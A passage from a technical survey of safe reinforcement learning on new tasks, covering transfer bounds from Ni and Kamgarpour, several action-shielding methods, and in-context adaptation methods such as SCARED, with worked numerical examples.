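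A 95% guarantee is harder to get for training and testing together than for testing alone. The main theorem holds with probability at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta\ln\mathcal{C}$, where $\mathcal{C}$ measures how varied the tasks are. At $\delta = 0.05$ this bound is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the two phases together, although testing is safe with probability 95% if training has succeeded. If $\mathcal{C}$ is 10, a 95% guarantee for both phases needs a $\delta$ of about 0.001. The first wait then grows only to about 63,000 episodes, but training has to start with about 48 million simulated tasks instead of 3,600.

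### How many tasks cover the distribution

The measure $\mathcal{C}$ is the covering number. For a radius $\varepsilon$, it is the smallest number of reference tasks such that a new task from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of at least one of them with probability $1-\delta$ or more:

$$\mathcal{C}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{D},\delta) = \min\Big\{m : \Pr_{\mathcal{M}\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{M} \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of some } \mathcal{M}_1,\dots,\mathcal{M}_m\big] \ge 1-\delta\Big\}.$$

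If tasks differ in one number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the radius is 0.01, each reference task covers an interval of length 0.02, so about 50 are enough. If three such numbers vary independently, covering the family takes about $50^3 = 125{,}000$ reference tasks.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that their algorithm finds a feasible policy whose expected reward is within about $\varepsilon$ of the best, using

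$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{C}_{r}(\mathcal{D},\delta)}{\xi^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{5}}\right) \text{ samples}, \qquad r = \xi\,\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)^3,$$

where the tilde hides logarithms. The size of the environment does not appear. A robot may have millions of possible states, but if only ten kinds of floor exist, the system just has to find out which floor it is on.

The radius $r$ has to be small because small differences between tasks add up over an episode. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy's expected reward or cost can differ between two tasks by up to 190 times the distance between them. If the margin is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 (1% of the highest possible reward), $r$ is 0.0001. Even if tasks differ only in a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, covering them at that radius takes 5,000 reference tasks.

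The margin $\xi$ enters the bound twice. Halving it multiplies the number of samples by four, because that number scales with $1/\xi^2$. It also halves the radius, which doubles the covering number if tasks vary evenly in one respect and multiplies it by eight if they vary in three. Starting from a safe policy with a large margin therefore means fewer samples are needed to find a better policy, even if the safe policy itself earns little reward.

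A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this formula by more than logarithmic factors for every distribution. The proof uses an environment in which a branching path leads to many gates. Each gate leads to a state where one action keeps the system in place with a certain probability. The tasks differ only in a small change to one of these probabilities, so the system has to sample behind every gate to learn which task it faces. The result holds even if the system can query any state and action of the new task directly, as in a simulator.

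In their summary of the work, Ni and Kamgarpour call the guarantees "essentially the best achievable". This is true for the hardest distributions, but a particular family of tasks may be much easier. They note that, without constraints, a system needs fewer samples when its tasks are easy to tell apart. For example, if a task has its own warning light, the system can identify it from one observation, however many other tasks there are.

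### Comparison with learning from the safe policy alone

Comparing the algorithm with methods that start from a safe policy but have no experience of other tasks can show what the candidates contribute. One such method is DOPE+, from *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024). It learns a model of the task by counting what follows each action in each state, and it adds an allowance for error to every estimated cost. With high probability, a new policy that meets the budget under these inflated costs also meets it under the real ones. Early on, the allowances are too large for any new policy to pass, so the system uses the safe policy, whose expected cost it must know in advance.

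A second method, LB-SGD, needs no model. As Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, applied it, the method adjusts the policy's parameters to increase

$$J_R(\pi) + \eta\,\log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin $d - J_C$ approaches zero, which keeps the policy from reaching the limit. With $\eta = 0.1$, a small change in the margin affects the objective a tenth as much as an equal change in reward when the margin is 1, and 10 times as much when the margin is 0.01.

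With high probability, both methods keep every policy feasible during learning. The bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the number of actions.

| Method | Knowledge at the start | Samples needed | Effect of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LB-SGD | Safe policy | $\varepsilon^{-6}(1-\gamma)^{-22}$ | 64 times as many |
| DOPE+ | Safe policy and its cost | $\xi^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-6}S^2A$ | 4 times as many |
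| Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm | Safe policy and candidates | $\xi^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-5}\,\mathcal{C}_r$ | 4 times as many, and $\mathcal{C}_r$ grows |

The bound for the candidates has the covering number where the DOPE+ bound has $S^2A/(1-\gamma)$. Which bound is better depends on how many properties vary between tasks. The next table compares them for $\gamma = 0.9$, $\xi = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, when each property is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the system has four possible actions.

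| Properties that vary | Reference tasks | Samples relative to DOPE+, 7 × 7 grid | Samples relative to DOPE+, 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 19 times fewer | 800,000 times fewer |
| 2 | 25 million | 260 times more | 160 times fewer |
| 3 | 125 billion | 1.3 million times more | 31 times more |

When $d$ properties vary evenly (here $d$ is a count, not the budget), the covering number grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$, and earlier tasks soon stop helping. A concentrated distribution delays this. If each of the three properties varied over only a hundredth of the range, the number of reference tasks would fall from 125 billion to 125,000. Ni and Kamgarpour give bell-shaped distributions as the favourable case, but for a bell curve of width $\sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, the covering number still grows like $(\sigma/\varepsilon)^d$. The covering number therefore depends less on the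 bell shape than on how narrow the curve is and how many properties vary.

The benefit is also temporary, because with enough episodes a system can learn the new task from scratch. Ye and colleagues proved that, without constraints, training on other tasks improves long-run performance by at most a constant factor. Earlier experience helps most when data are scarce, but the safety rule in Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm keeps the system from using its candidates then.

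DOPE+ has a similar problem. Its allowance includes a term of at least $10^4H^2S^2/N$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ is the number of states, and $N$ is the number of times the system has tried an action in a given state at a given step. On a 7 × 7 grid with ten-step episodes, $N$ would have to exceed two billion before this term fell below 1, the highest cost of a step. Yu and colleagues tested DOPE+ for 200,000 episodes on a task with three states. Even there, the full allowance would have ruled out every new policy, so any useful test has to use a smaller one. Such bounds show how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but they are a poor guide to how many episodes a real system needs.

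### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid. The system earns a reward of 10 at every step after it reaches a goal and receives a penalty of 10 for entering unsafe cells in the third and fifth columns. The direct route runs along the fourth column, between the unsafe cells. At each step, a random move replaces the intended one with some probability. The best policy takes the direct route when that probability is low and the long way round the edge when it is high.

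In this comparison, Xu and Zhu's method stayed safe after a cautious shared start, and DOPE+, LB-SGD and Ni and Kamgarpour's own algorithm also kept the expected cost within the budget of 1.5. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm had about 50% less regret than the best of the others, so its candidates did help it lose less reward while learning.

The budget still allows a fair number of unsafe episodes. With a discount factor of 0.9, one step in an unsafe cell after five moves counts as $10\times0.9^5 = 5.9$ against the budget. A policy could do this in a quarter of its episodes and stay within the budget.

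The test is also very favourable to transfer. Only the noise level varies, while the unsafe cells and the goal stay fixed, so a short list of candidates covers the whole family of tasks. The designers could also find the safe policy without searching over tasks, because any policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is feasible at all lower ones. Most families have no single worst task like this. A robot may need to brake earlier on a slippery floor but keep its speed up on a slope, so a policy designed for one may fail on the other.

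The experiment also does not confirm that the written rule is practical. The theory assumes costs of at most 1 per step, so the grid's costs and budget must be divided by ten, which leaves a budget of 0.15. Even a policy that never enters an unsafe cell then has a margin of only 0.15. The first wait would last over two million episodes, and the first weight on a candidate would be about 1 in 134. To improve on the safe policy, the system must either run for longer than that or use a less cautious rule, which the theorem would not cover.

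### One policy that is safe everywhere

The method works only if the safe policy keeps the same positive margin $\xi$ on every task in the family. Ni and Kamgarpour call this the simultaneous Slater's condition, after a standard condition in optimization that requires a solution strictly inside the limits.

In SafeDarkRoom, standing still satisfies the condition with the entire budget as its margin, but the system earns nothing before the first change of weight. The condition is harder to meet for a moving car, and the worst task determines the margin. Suppose a policy of driving slowly has a margin of 4 on dry roads, 2 on wet roads and 0.5 on ice. Adding ice to a family of dry and wet roads cuts the margin $\xi$ from 2 to 0.5, which multiplies the sample bound by 16 before any growth in the covering number. If slow driving exceeds the budget on ice and no other policy does better, the guarantee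 no longer holds even for dry roads.

Such a policy can be hard to find even when one exists. Related research judges a policy by its worst-case violation over a set of possible environments. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) points out that nobody had proved that the usual penalty-based approach solves this problem correctly.

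The condition is also stricter than necessary, because Ni and Kamgarpour consider only policies that choose each action from the current state alone. Some families of tasks have no safe policy of this kind, but a policy with memory could be safe on every task in the family. For example, it could test a car's grip before a bend.

### A task from outside the family

If the new task lies outside the training distribution, the main danger is that the safe policy is no longer safe there. The later steps are less at risk because they rely on measurements from the new task. Before the system gives a candidate any weight, it measures the safe policy's margin on that task and assumes the worst about the candidate. Before each later increase, it measures the current mixture. The expected cost therefore stays within the budget with high probability, as long as the safe policy is feasible on the new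 task. The safety of the first attempts thus depends on earlier tasks only through the safe policy.

If the supposedly safe policy is unsafe, the test is slow to detect this. In a run of 100,000 planned episodes, the test still allows a gap of almost 18 between the observed and predicted margins after the first ten episodes, out of a maximum possible gap of 20. If the policy has a predicted margin of 1 but actually exceeds the budget by 1, the test needs about 800 episodes to reject the first candidate. The system then discards those data and starts counting again for the next candidate, still running the same unsafe policy. With 100 candidates that all make the same wrong prediction, it would run about 80,000 episodes over budget before rejecting them all.

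The algorithm does not specify what to do when no candidates are left, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave distribution shifts to future work. A designer could treat the loss of every candidate as a sign that the task is outside the family and stop the system. A separate check on whether the safe policy is over budget would give a warning sooner, without having to reject the candidates one by one.

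## How can a shield block unsafe actions when the new task's rules are unknown?

A shield checks each action that the policy proposes and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. It can therefore stop a bad candidate partway through an episode, which Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm cannot do. SOOPER's check is a shield in this sense, and so is a rule check on a language agent's tool calls. If the shield classifies actions correctly, the system stays safe even when its policy is random. On a new task it may misclassify them, because classifying an action requires predicting its effects.

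### The classic shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. The shield needs a safety rule, such as "the tank must never overflow", and an abstract model, which lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the system picks the actions and the environment picks the worst outcome that the model allows. It finds every state from which the system can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in this set.

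Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff at a speed of 0, 1 or 2. At each step it can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1. It then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. It goes over the edge when the distance reaches 0. A car one cell from the edge at speed 2 has not fallen yet, but even if it brakes, it moves one cell and falls. The algorithm marks this state as lost, along with any other state from which every action leads to a fall or to a lost state. It repeats the search until it finds no more lost states.

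| Cells to the edge, speed | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells, speed 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked (leads to 1 cell, speed 2) |
| 3 cells, speed 2 | Allowed | Blocked (leads to 1 cell, speed 2) | Not possible |
| 2 cells, speed 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked (falls) |
| 2 cells, speed 2 | Allowed | Blocked (falls) | Not possible |
| 1 cell, speed 2 | Falls | Falls | Not possible |

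Accelerating from 3 cells at speed 1 leaves the car on solid ground, so a check that looked only one step ahead would allow it.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. Its valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened and lets in up to 2 litres per second, while the outflow may be zero. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank, so the shield blocks opening it above 93. In another test, a simulated car with a shield never crashed while learning to drive round a block, but an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

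Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary. Each blocked action, such as pressing the untried grey button, could lead to a violation in at least one task that fits both the model and everything observed so far. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

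### When the model leaves something out

If the road to the cliff is icy, the car slides one extra cell whenever it brakes. The shield built for a dry road lets the car come within 3 cells of the edge at speed 2. On ice, braking there takes the car to 1 cell from the edge at speed 1, and braking again takes it over the edge, even though the shield would have approved every action.

An inexact model can still prevent this if it includes every outcome that can really happen. If the model allowed for a slide each time the car brakes, the shield would make the car brake at 5 cells instead of holding speed 2. The car would then be safe on both surfaces, though it would sometimes brake needlessly on dry ones.

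Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove a general version of this for systems that can observe only part of their situation. Their shield tracks every state the system might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. For rules of the form "never enter these states", the shield remains valid as long as the model includes every transition possible in the real task. Extra transitions in the model make the shield more cautious but no less safe, and the shield does not need to know the transitions' probabilities.

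Researchers tested such shields on six small grid tasks with five standard learning algorithms, and counted violations for one of them, REINFORCE. It broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of its 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with one. The protection starts with the first step of the first episode. But the researchers took the shield's model of possible transitions from the tasks themselves. For a new task, someone would have to list those transitions without leaving out a dangerous one.

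### Learning the model from nothing

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield designed to work without any prior model. The shield records the system's actions and their results, and builds an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that reproduces everything recorded so far. At first each distinct history has its own state. The algorithm then merges states that seem to behave alike, so that the shield can generalize. Suppose a robot goes north from one spot and hits a wall. If the same long sequence of actions has had the same results from a second spot as from the first, the algorithm may merge the two, and the shield will then block going north from both.

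With little data, few observations contradict merging states, so the standard algorithm merges them too readily and blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore require the states' behaviour to match over a longer stretch before merging them. They also treat every untried action as safe, since the system could not explore otherwise.

As a result, the shield blocks nothing at the first step and does not guarantee safety during the first episodes. The guarantee holds only in the limit, after the system has explored enough for the automaton to be correct. It also requires that the same actions by the system and its surroundings always have the same result.

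Dynamic shielding reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour on all seven simulated tasks. In a car-racing game, the average fell by about 77%, from 180 episodes to roughly 41. In a grid where a robot had to avoid the walls and another robot, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. These counts cover whole training runs of 100,000 steps or more. The improvement must come from later episodes, because a shield built without data on any accidents cannot prevent the first one.

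### Estimating how likely harm is

Knowing every possible outcome is not always enough for a useful shield. If every action carries some small chance of disaster, a classic shield can find no state from which safety is certain. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of possible transitions, as Carr and colleagues do, but tolerate a small risk and estimate the probabilities during learning. Their shield allows the actions

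$$\{a : P_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \ge 1-\theta\},$$

where $P_{\text{safe}}(s,a)$ is the highest achievable probability of staying safe for the next $h$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The default values are $\theta = 5\%$ and $h = 100$. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

The system counts the outcomes of its actions and uses the counts to estimate a range for each outcome's probability. A robust shield uses the worst value in the range, and an optimistic one uses the best. If the chance of disaster lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

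The range narrows slowly. Under the default settings, starting from the widest possible range, the upper limit on an action's failure probability after $n$ tries without a failure is $10/(10+n)$, so lowering it to 5% takes 190 such tries. If the total risk of a route of 100 equally uncertain steps must stay below 5%, each step would need about 19,500 such tries. These ranges carry no statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues also tested ranges that do. With a 10% chance of error spread over 1,000 transitions, those ranges would need roughly 2,000 tries, instead of 190, to lower the limit for a single action to 5%.

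A robust shield has no counts at the first step, so it rates nearly every action as unsafe and mostly falls back on the least unsafe ones. It can still rule out outcomes that the list of transitions excludes, but it sets no useful limit on the risk of the first episodes. The shield first changes after 1,000 episodes, so the first ten attempts all use the initial version. To explore, the system also ignores the shield at a random 5% of steps, which gives a 99.4% chance of ignoring it at least once in a 100-step episode.

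Brorholt and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. On most of them, it led to about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities, which suggests that the estimates were good enough for the routes the system took. They plot these violations as running totals over thousands of episodes, which is too coarse to show the first ten. After training, between 0% and 8.3% of episodes were unsafe, depending on the task.

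The shield helped most when the task rewarded dangerous behavior. In a task that rewards flying close to a gravity well, ordinary learning produced a policy that crashed in 99.2% of episodes, despite a penalty for crashing. The shield reduced this to 3.9%, but it also lowered the average reward from 30 to 8.

How far ahead the shield looks can matter as much as its estimates. In one task, the system chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at every step, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the dangerous road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road every time. Like accelerating towards the cliff, choosing the dangerous road causes no immediate harm.

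### Inferring hidden dynamics

Counting outcomes works for tasks with a few thousand states, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use a family of tasks that differ in physical properties the system cannot observe, such as mass and friction. Before the new task, they train a set of functions $g_1,\dots,g_k$ on 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The predicted next state is then a weighted sum,

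$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

On the new task, the functions stay fixed, and the system only has to find the weights $b_i$ that best fit the transitions observed so far. This takes much less data than learning the physics again.

When the robot comes near a hazard, the shield samples several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. A candidate's score is its predicted clearance minus twice an error margin $\Gamma_t$. Clearance is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the required minimum distance. The margin counts twice because the predictions for the robot and the obstacle could both be wrong. If the predicted clearance is 0.10 and the margin is 0.03, the score is 0.04 and the shield allows the action. Raising the margin to 0.06 lowers the score to −0.02, and the shield rejects the action. If every candidate fails, the shield takes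 the one with the highest score.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. Kwon and colleagues aim for a margin that at most 2% of errors exceed. In the standard version of the method, a system with 100 recorded errors would use the 99th smallest as its margin. With fewer than 49 errors, it cannot set a finite margin at the 2% level, so a calibrated margin is impossible at the first step. Kwon and colleagues collect errors during the first 100 steps of every episode, while the shield runs without the margin, using only the trained functions and a first guess at the weights.

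Their theorem bounds the share of steps that cause harm, averaged over an endless run:

$$\text{long-run cost rate} \le \delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the 2% target, and $\bar\epsilon$ allows for times when the shield finds no safe action. Even if $\bar\epsilon$ is zero, a rate of 2% allows 20 collisions in 1,000 steps. Because the guarantee covers only the average over an endless run, it does not limit collisions in the first 100 steps. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* presents another method that adjusts its margins this way. Its guarantee also holds only in the long run and limits how often the filter's uncertainty estimate is wrong.

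In simulation, Kwon and colleagues tested two robots on four tasks each, with more obstacles than in training and physical properties outside the training range. They combined the shield with a training method that steers the policy away from unsafe actions. The combination balanced reward and safety cost better than six standard methods, even though those methods received the true physical properties as input. The full safety check ran on only 7% to 29% of steps. The reported cost rates are averages over whole episodes, so they don't show whether the uncalibrated first 100 steps were more dangerous than the rest.

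Lu et al. (2025), in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, tested an adaptive shield on a physical Turtlebot 2 robot. The shield starts from an approximate model and becomes more conservative where the model does not match reality. The robot learned safely with minimal human intervention. This approach works best when the mismatch shows up during harmless driving, before the robot is near an obstacle.

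A shield is safer if it starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as data arrive. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), an expert supplies a model with adjustable bounds on its unknown quantities, a fallback policy, and proven rules for updating the bounds from observations. The shield also has a total allowance for error, such as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and each update from noisy data uses up part of it. If each update uses a hundredth of the allowance, the shield can make 100 updates and must then keep the bounds it has. The shield must decide whether to use an observation without regard to its value, and may not count it again in a later control cycle, so that it can't pick out lucky readings. The shield can guarantee safety from the first step if the expert's model is correct.

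### When the task keeps changing

The shields of Kwon and colleagues and of Brorholt and colleagues assume that the dynamics stay the same at least for a whole episode. But traffic can become denser, or a road more slippery, while a system is still adapting. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, built a method called LILAC+ for such changes. In a simulated driving task, LILAC+ describes the current conditions by the density of traffic, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the level of sensor noise. It then forecasts how these will change over the next $H$ steps and calculates

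$$\rho = \frac{\text{predicted change}/H}{v_{\text{cap}}}.$$

The denominator $v_{\text{cap}}$ is an estimate of how fast the system can safely adapt. It is based on the largest recent change after which the system returned to permitted actions without an emergency fallback. If $\rho$ is above 1, conditions are likely to change faster than the system can adapt, so LILAC+ tightens its limits, for example by requiring larger gaps between cars.

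It also spreads the remaining cost budget $B$ over the remaining $N$ steps, and allows less per step when the outlook is bad:

$$\tau = \frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R+\beta\max(0,\rho-1)}.$$

Here $R$ is the predicted level of risk, and the designer chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With a budget of 10 and 50 steps left, the basic limit is 0.2 per step. If $\alpha R = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 1.5$, the limit falls to 0.1.

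At the first step, when LILAC+ has the least evidence, it has not yet recovered from any change, so it uses a conservative default for $v_{\text{cap}}$. Its guarantee depends on accurate estimates and forecasts of the conditions, correctly chosen limits, and at least one permitted action or a workable fallback. In the experiments, LILAC+ read the current conditions directly from the simulator, but a real car on an unfamiliar road would have to infer them.

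Under the strongest changes, a system with no limits had 165 violations on average, one with fixed limits had 4.8, and LILAC+ had 1.6. Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations. Adapting the limits removed about two-thirds of the rest and reduced the reward by a further 8%. These results suggest that a good fixed rule, available from the start, can matter more than a clever way of adjusting it. However, the systems were measured after training, so the results are not evidence about early learning.

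### Blocking too much or too little

A robust shield treats an action the system has hardly tried like one known to be risky. If it blocks both, the system never gets the data that could show the rarely tried action is safe. When Brorholt and colleagues made random exploration obey the shield as well, the system tended to stop trying new actions once it had found one permitted route. On two of the five tasks, this kept it from finding better routes.

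Too much caution can even make a system less safe. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, robust shields kept the system on the first tolerable route it found. That route looked safe because the system had used it often, while a safer route it had not tried looked dangerous. When Brorholt and colleagues updated the shield every 250 episodes, 12.9% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% when they updated it every 2,000. Near the gravity well, however, frequent updates led to no unsafe episodes but a negative reward, while infrequent updates led to 8.2% unsafe episodes and a much higher reward. A designer who does not know the new task cannot tell in advance how often to update the shield.

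An optimistic shield avoids the deadlock by letting the system discover dangers through accidents, but it can later block too many actions if it generalizes badly. In the grid with two robots, 73% of the final test episodes were safe with dynamic shielding, compared with 80% without a shield. Waga and colleagues think that merging states probably made the shield treat some useful actions as dangerous.

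Even a correct shield can reduce performance when time is short. In Refuel, one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a rover must cross a small grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. It can recharge at stations, but its movements and its readings of position and battery level are uncertain. Just before the rover might stray too far from a station, the shield makes it go back and recharge, so it may need several tries to get across. In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reaches the goal. The unshielded rover relies on lucky movements and often arrives in under 13 steps, but it sometimes runs out of energy on the way.

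The unshielded rover earns more reward in these short episodes. But arriving earns 10 points, while an empty battery only ends the episode, so the reward hardly reflects the failures the shield is meant to prevent. The unshielded rover's advantage fades as episodes get longer and the shielded rover has time for more tries. A shield may therefore look useless in a short trial that counts only completed tasks.

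With enough time, shields often help performance too. In a maze of hidden traps, a system that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore saw successful episodes early and learned faster.

The policy can come to depend on this help. Carr and colleagues removed the shield after 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes. When they removed it suddenly, an average of 1,867 episodes broke the rule during training. When they phased it out, so that the policy gradually experienced the consequences of its own choices, only 27 did. On a new task, a shield with a wrong model can also stop protecting the policy, which may never have learned to avoid the danger.

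## Can a system adapt safely by reading its own history?

A policy that relies on a shield may never learn to avoid danger itself. With in-context adaptation, the policy itself handles avoidance. Its parameters stay fixed, but it adjusts its actions in response to the record of its earlier steps and episodes. Whether it avoids an obstacle it has already hit depends on what its training rewarded.

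### Two ways to train such a policy

A system can learn to adapt from its own history through reinforcement learning over several episodes at a time. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory, stored as a set of numbers, from each step to the next. This memory persists across episodes of the same task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as slow and fast learning in one network. The parameters change only once every $K$ episodes, while the memory adapts at every step. Because training maximizes the total reward over all $K$ episodes, the network learns to explore early, when it has the most time left to use what it finds.

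That incentive works against early safety. Suppose a run lasts ten episodes, and a reckless search in the first loses 5 units of reward but gains 1 unit in each of the other nine. The total rises by 4, so training favours the search. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy trained this way may sacrifice its early attempts for a higher return later. Some training schemes go further and exclude the first episodes from the total. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that such a free exploration period allows more risk-taking.

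The other way is imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran an ordinary learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action $a_t$ from the current observation $o_t$ and the history $h_{t-1}$ before it, by minimizing

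$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The algorithm in the recordings keeps improving, so an accurate prediction has to account for how good its policy is now and how it will improve next. The history must span several episodes because little improvement is visible within one. On new tasks, the trained network improved by trial and error with its parameters fixed, and it needed less data than the algorithm it had imitated. A network that imitated only experts did much worse at choosing among ten options with unknown payoffs. Laskin and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure, because recordings of experts contain no learning to imitate.

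*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) reports that collecting enough histories can mean training thousands of separate systems, and that the ability to adapt from context can fade as training continues. Learning histories also pose a safety problem, because they start with the learner's accidents, and the training objective rewards copying these as much as copying the later successes.

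### A penalty for the worst episode

SCARED, the method that Moeini and colleagues introduced along with SafeDarkRoom, uses reinforcement learning over several episodes but adds a limit on each one. With $R_k$ and $C_k$ for the total reward and cost of episode $k$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d \;\text{ for every } k.$$

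The first episode has the same limit as the last, so a reckless search no longer pays if it breaks the budget.

The usual way to train under such limits is to give each one its own penalty multiplier. That would fix the number of episodes in advance, and the multipliers for late episodes would get fewer updates, which made training unstable. SCARED uses a single multiplier $\lambda$ and penalizes only overshoots:

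$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k R_k\Big] - \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C_k]-d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,\max_k\big(\mathbb{E}[C_k]-d\big)\Big).$$

Suppose the budget is 5 and three episodes have expected costs of 9, 4 and 2. The differences from the budget are 4, −1 and −3, which sum to zero, so a penalty on the plain sum would be zero even though the first episode exceeds the budget. SCARED penalizes only the 4. It also raises the multiplier by $4\eta$, because the worst episode alone determines the update.

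Moeini and colleagues prove that if the policy and the multiplier both stop changing, the policy meets the cost limit in every episode and earns as much reward as any policy that does. Once the multiplier exceeds the reward gained per extra unit of cost, the policy cannot benefit from exceeding the limit. The proof assumes that a feasible policy exists and that the penalized problem has the same optimum as the original one. It doesn't show that training reaches a point where both stop changing. Training cannot use the new task, so safety there depends on how well the network generalizes.

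The network also takes the remaining budget as an input, which starts at $d$ in each episode and falls with every cost. In SafeDarkRoom, training draws the budget at random between 1 and 15, so users can later choose a budget without retraining. In the tests, larger budgets led to higher reward in every environment. The highest cost in any episode of a run stayed close to the chosen budget, and nearly all episodes were within it. Because this maximum includes the first episode, it is better evidence of early safety than an average over episodes would be. However, the published curves still average over test tasks.

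### Hazards near the centre, hazards near the edge

Previous tests of in-context learning put the goal in places where it had not appeared during training. Moeini and colleagues argue that this can be too easy. If the training goals lie on the black squares of a chessboard and the test goals on the white ones, a network can succeed by interpolating between neighbours. They therefore changed the whole layout between training and testing. The system starts at the centre of the room, and the chance of placing an obstacle at distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r/2}$ in training and to $e^{r/2}$ in testing. A square at distance 4 is about a fifth as likely as one at distance 1 to get a given obstacle in training, but 4.5 times as likely in testing. The goals shift outwards in the same way.

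This changes the distribution, but it also makes the first few steps easier. The test rooms have fewer obstacles around the starting point than the training rooms did, and the danger comes later, on the approach to the goal. The reverse setup, with hazards at the edge in training and at the centre in testing, would test the first moves more severely.

The other environments are a point robot and a car that cannot sense obstacles, and two simulated runners, HalfCheetah and Ant, with new target speeds from the same range as in training. In all five environments, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes. Moeini and colleagues compared it with two methods that update parameters on the new task: SafeMeta, Xu and Zhu's safe policy with an update rule, and model-agnostic meta-learning with a cost penalty. SafeMeta earned relatively high reward on the running tasks, but its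 violations did not decline. Model-agnostic meta-learning with the penalty achieved neither high reward nor safety. A network distilled from the histories of a standard constrained algorithm did fairly well in SafeDarkRoom, but on Ant its cost rose and its reward fell over the episodes.

Moeini and colleagues conclude that updating parameters without reading earlier episodes is not enough to control safety during exploration. The comparison supports this conclusion for these tasks. But SafeMeta did stay safe in Ni and Kamgarpour's grid worlds, where it started from a policy designed for the worst case. Its failure in this comparison may therefore be due as much to its starting policy as to how it adapts.

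### Checking each action against the remaining budget

SCARED receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing forces it to respect that number. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added an explicit check. During training, four networks learn to predict the cost of the rest of the episode after each possible action, and the shield uses the highest of the four predictions, $\hat Q(a)$. With a remaining budget $B$, it replaces the policy's probability $\pi(a)$ with a weight

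$$w(a) = \pi(a)\,\exp\big(-\max(0,\;\hat Q(a)-B)\big)$$

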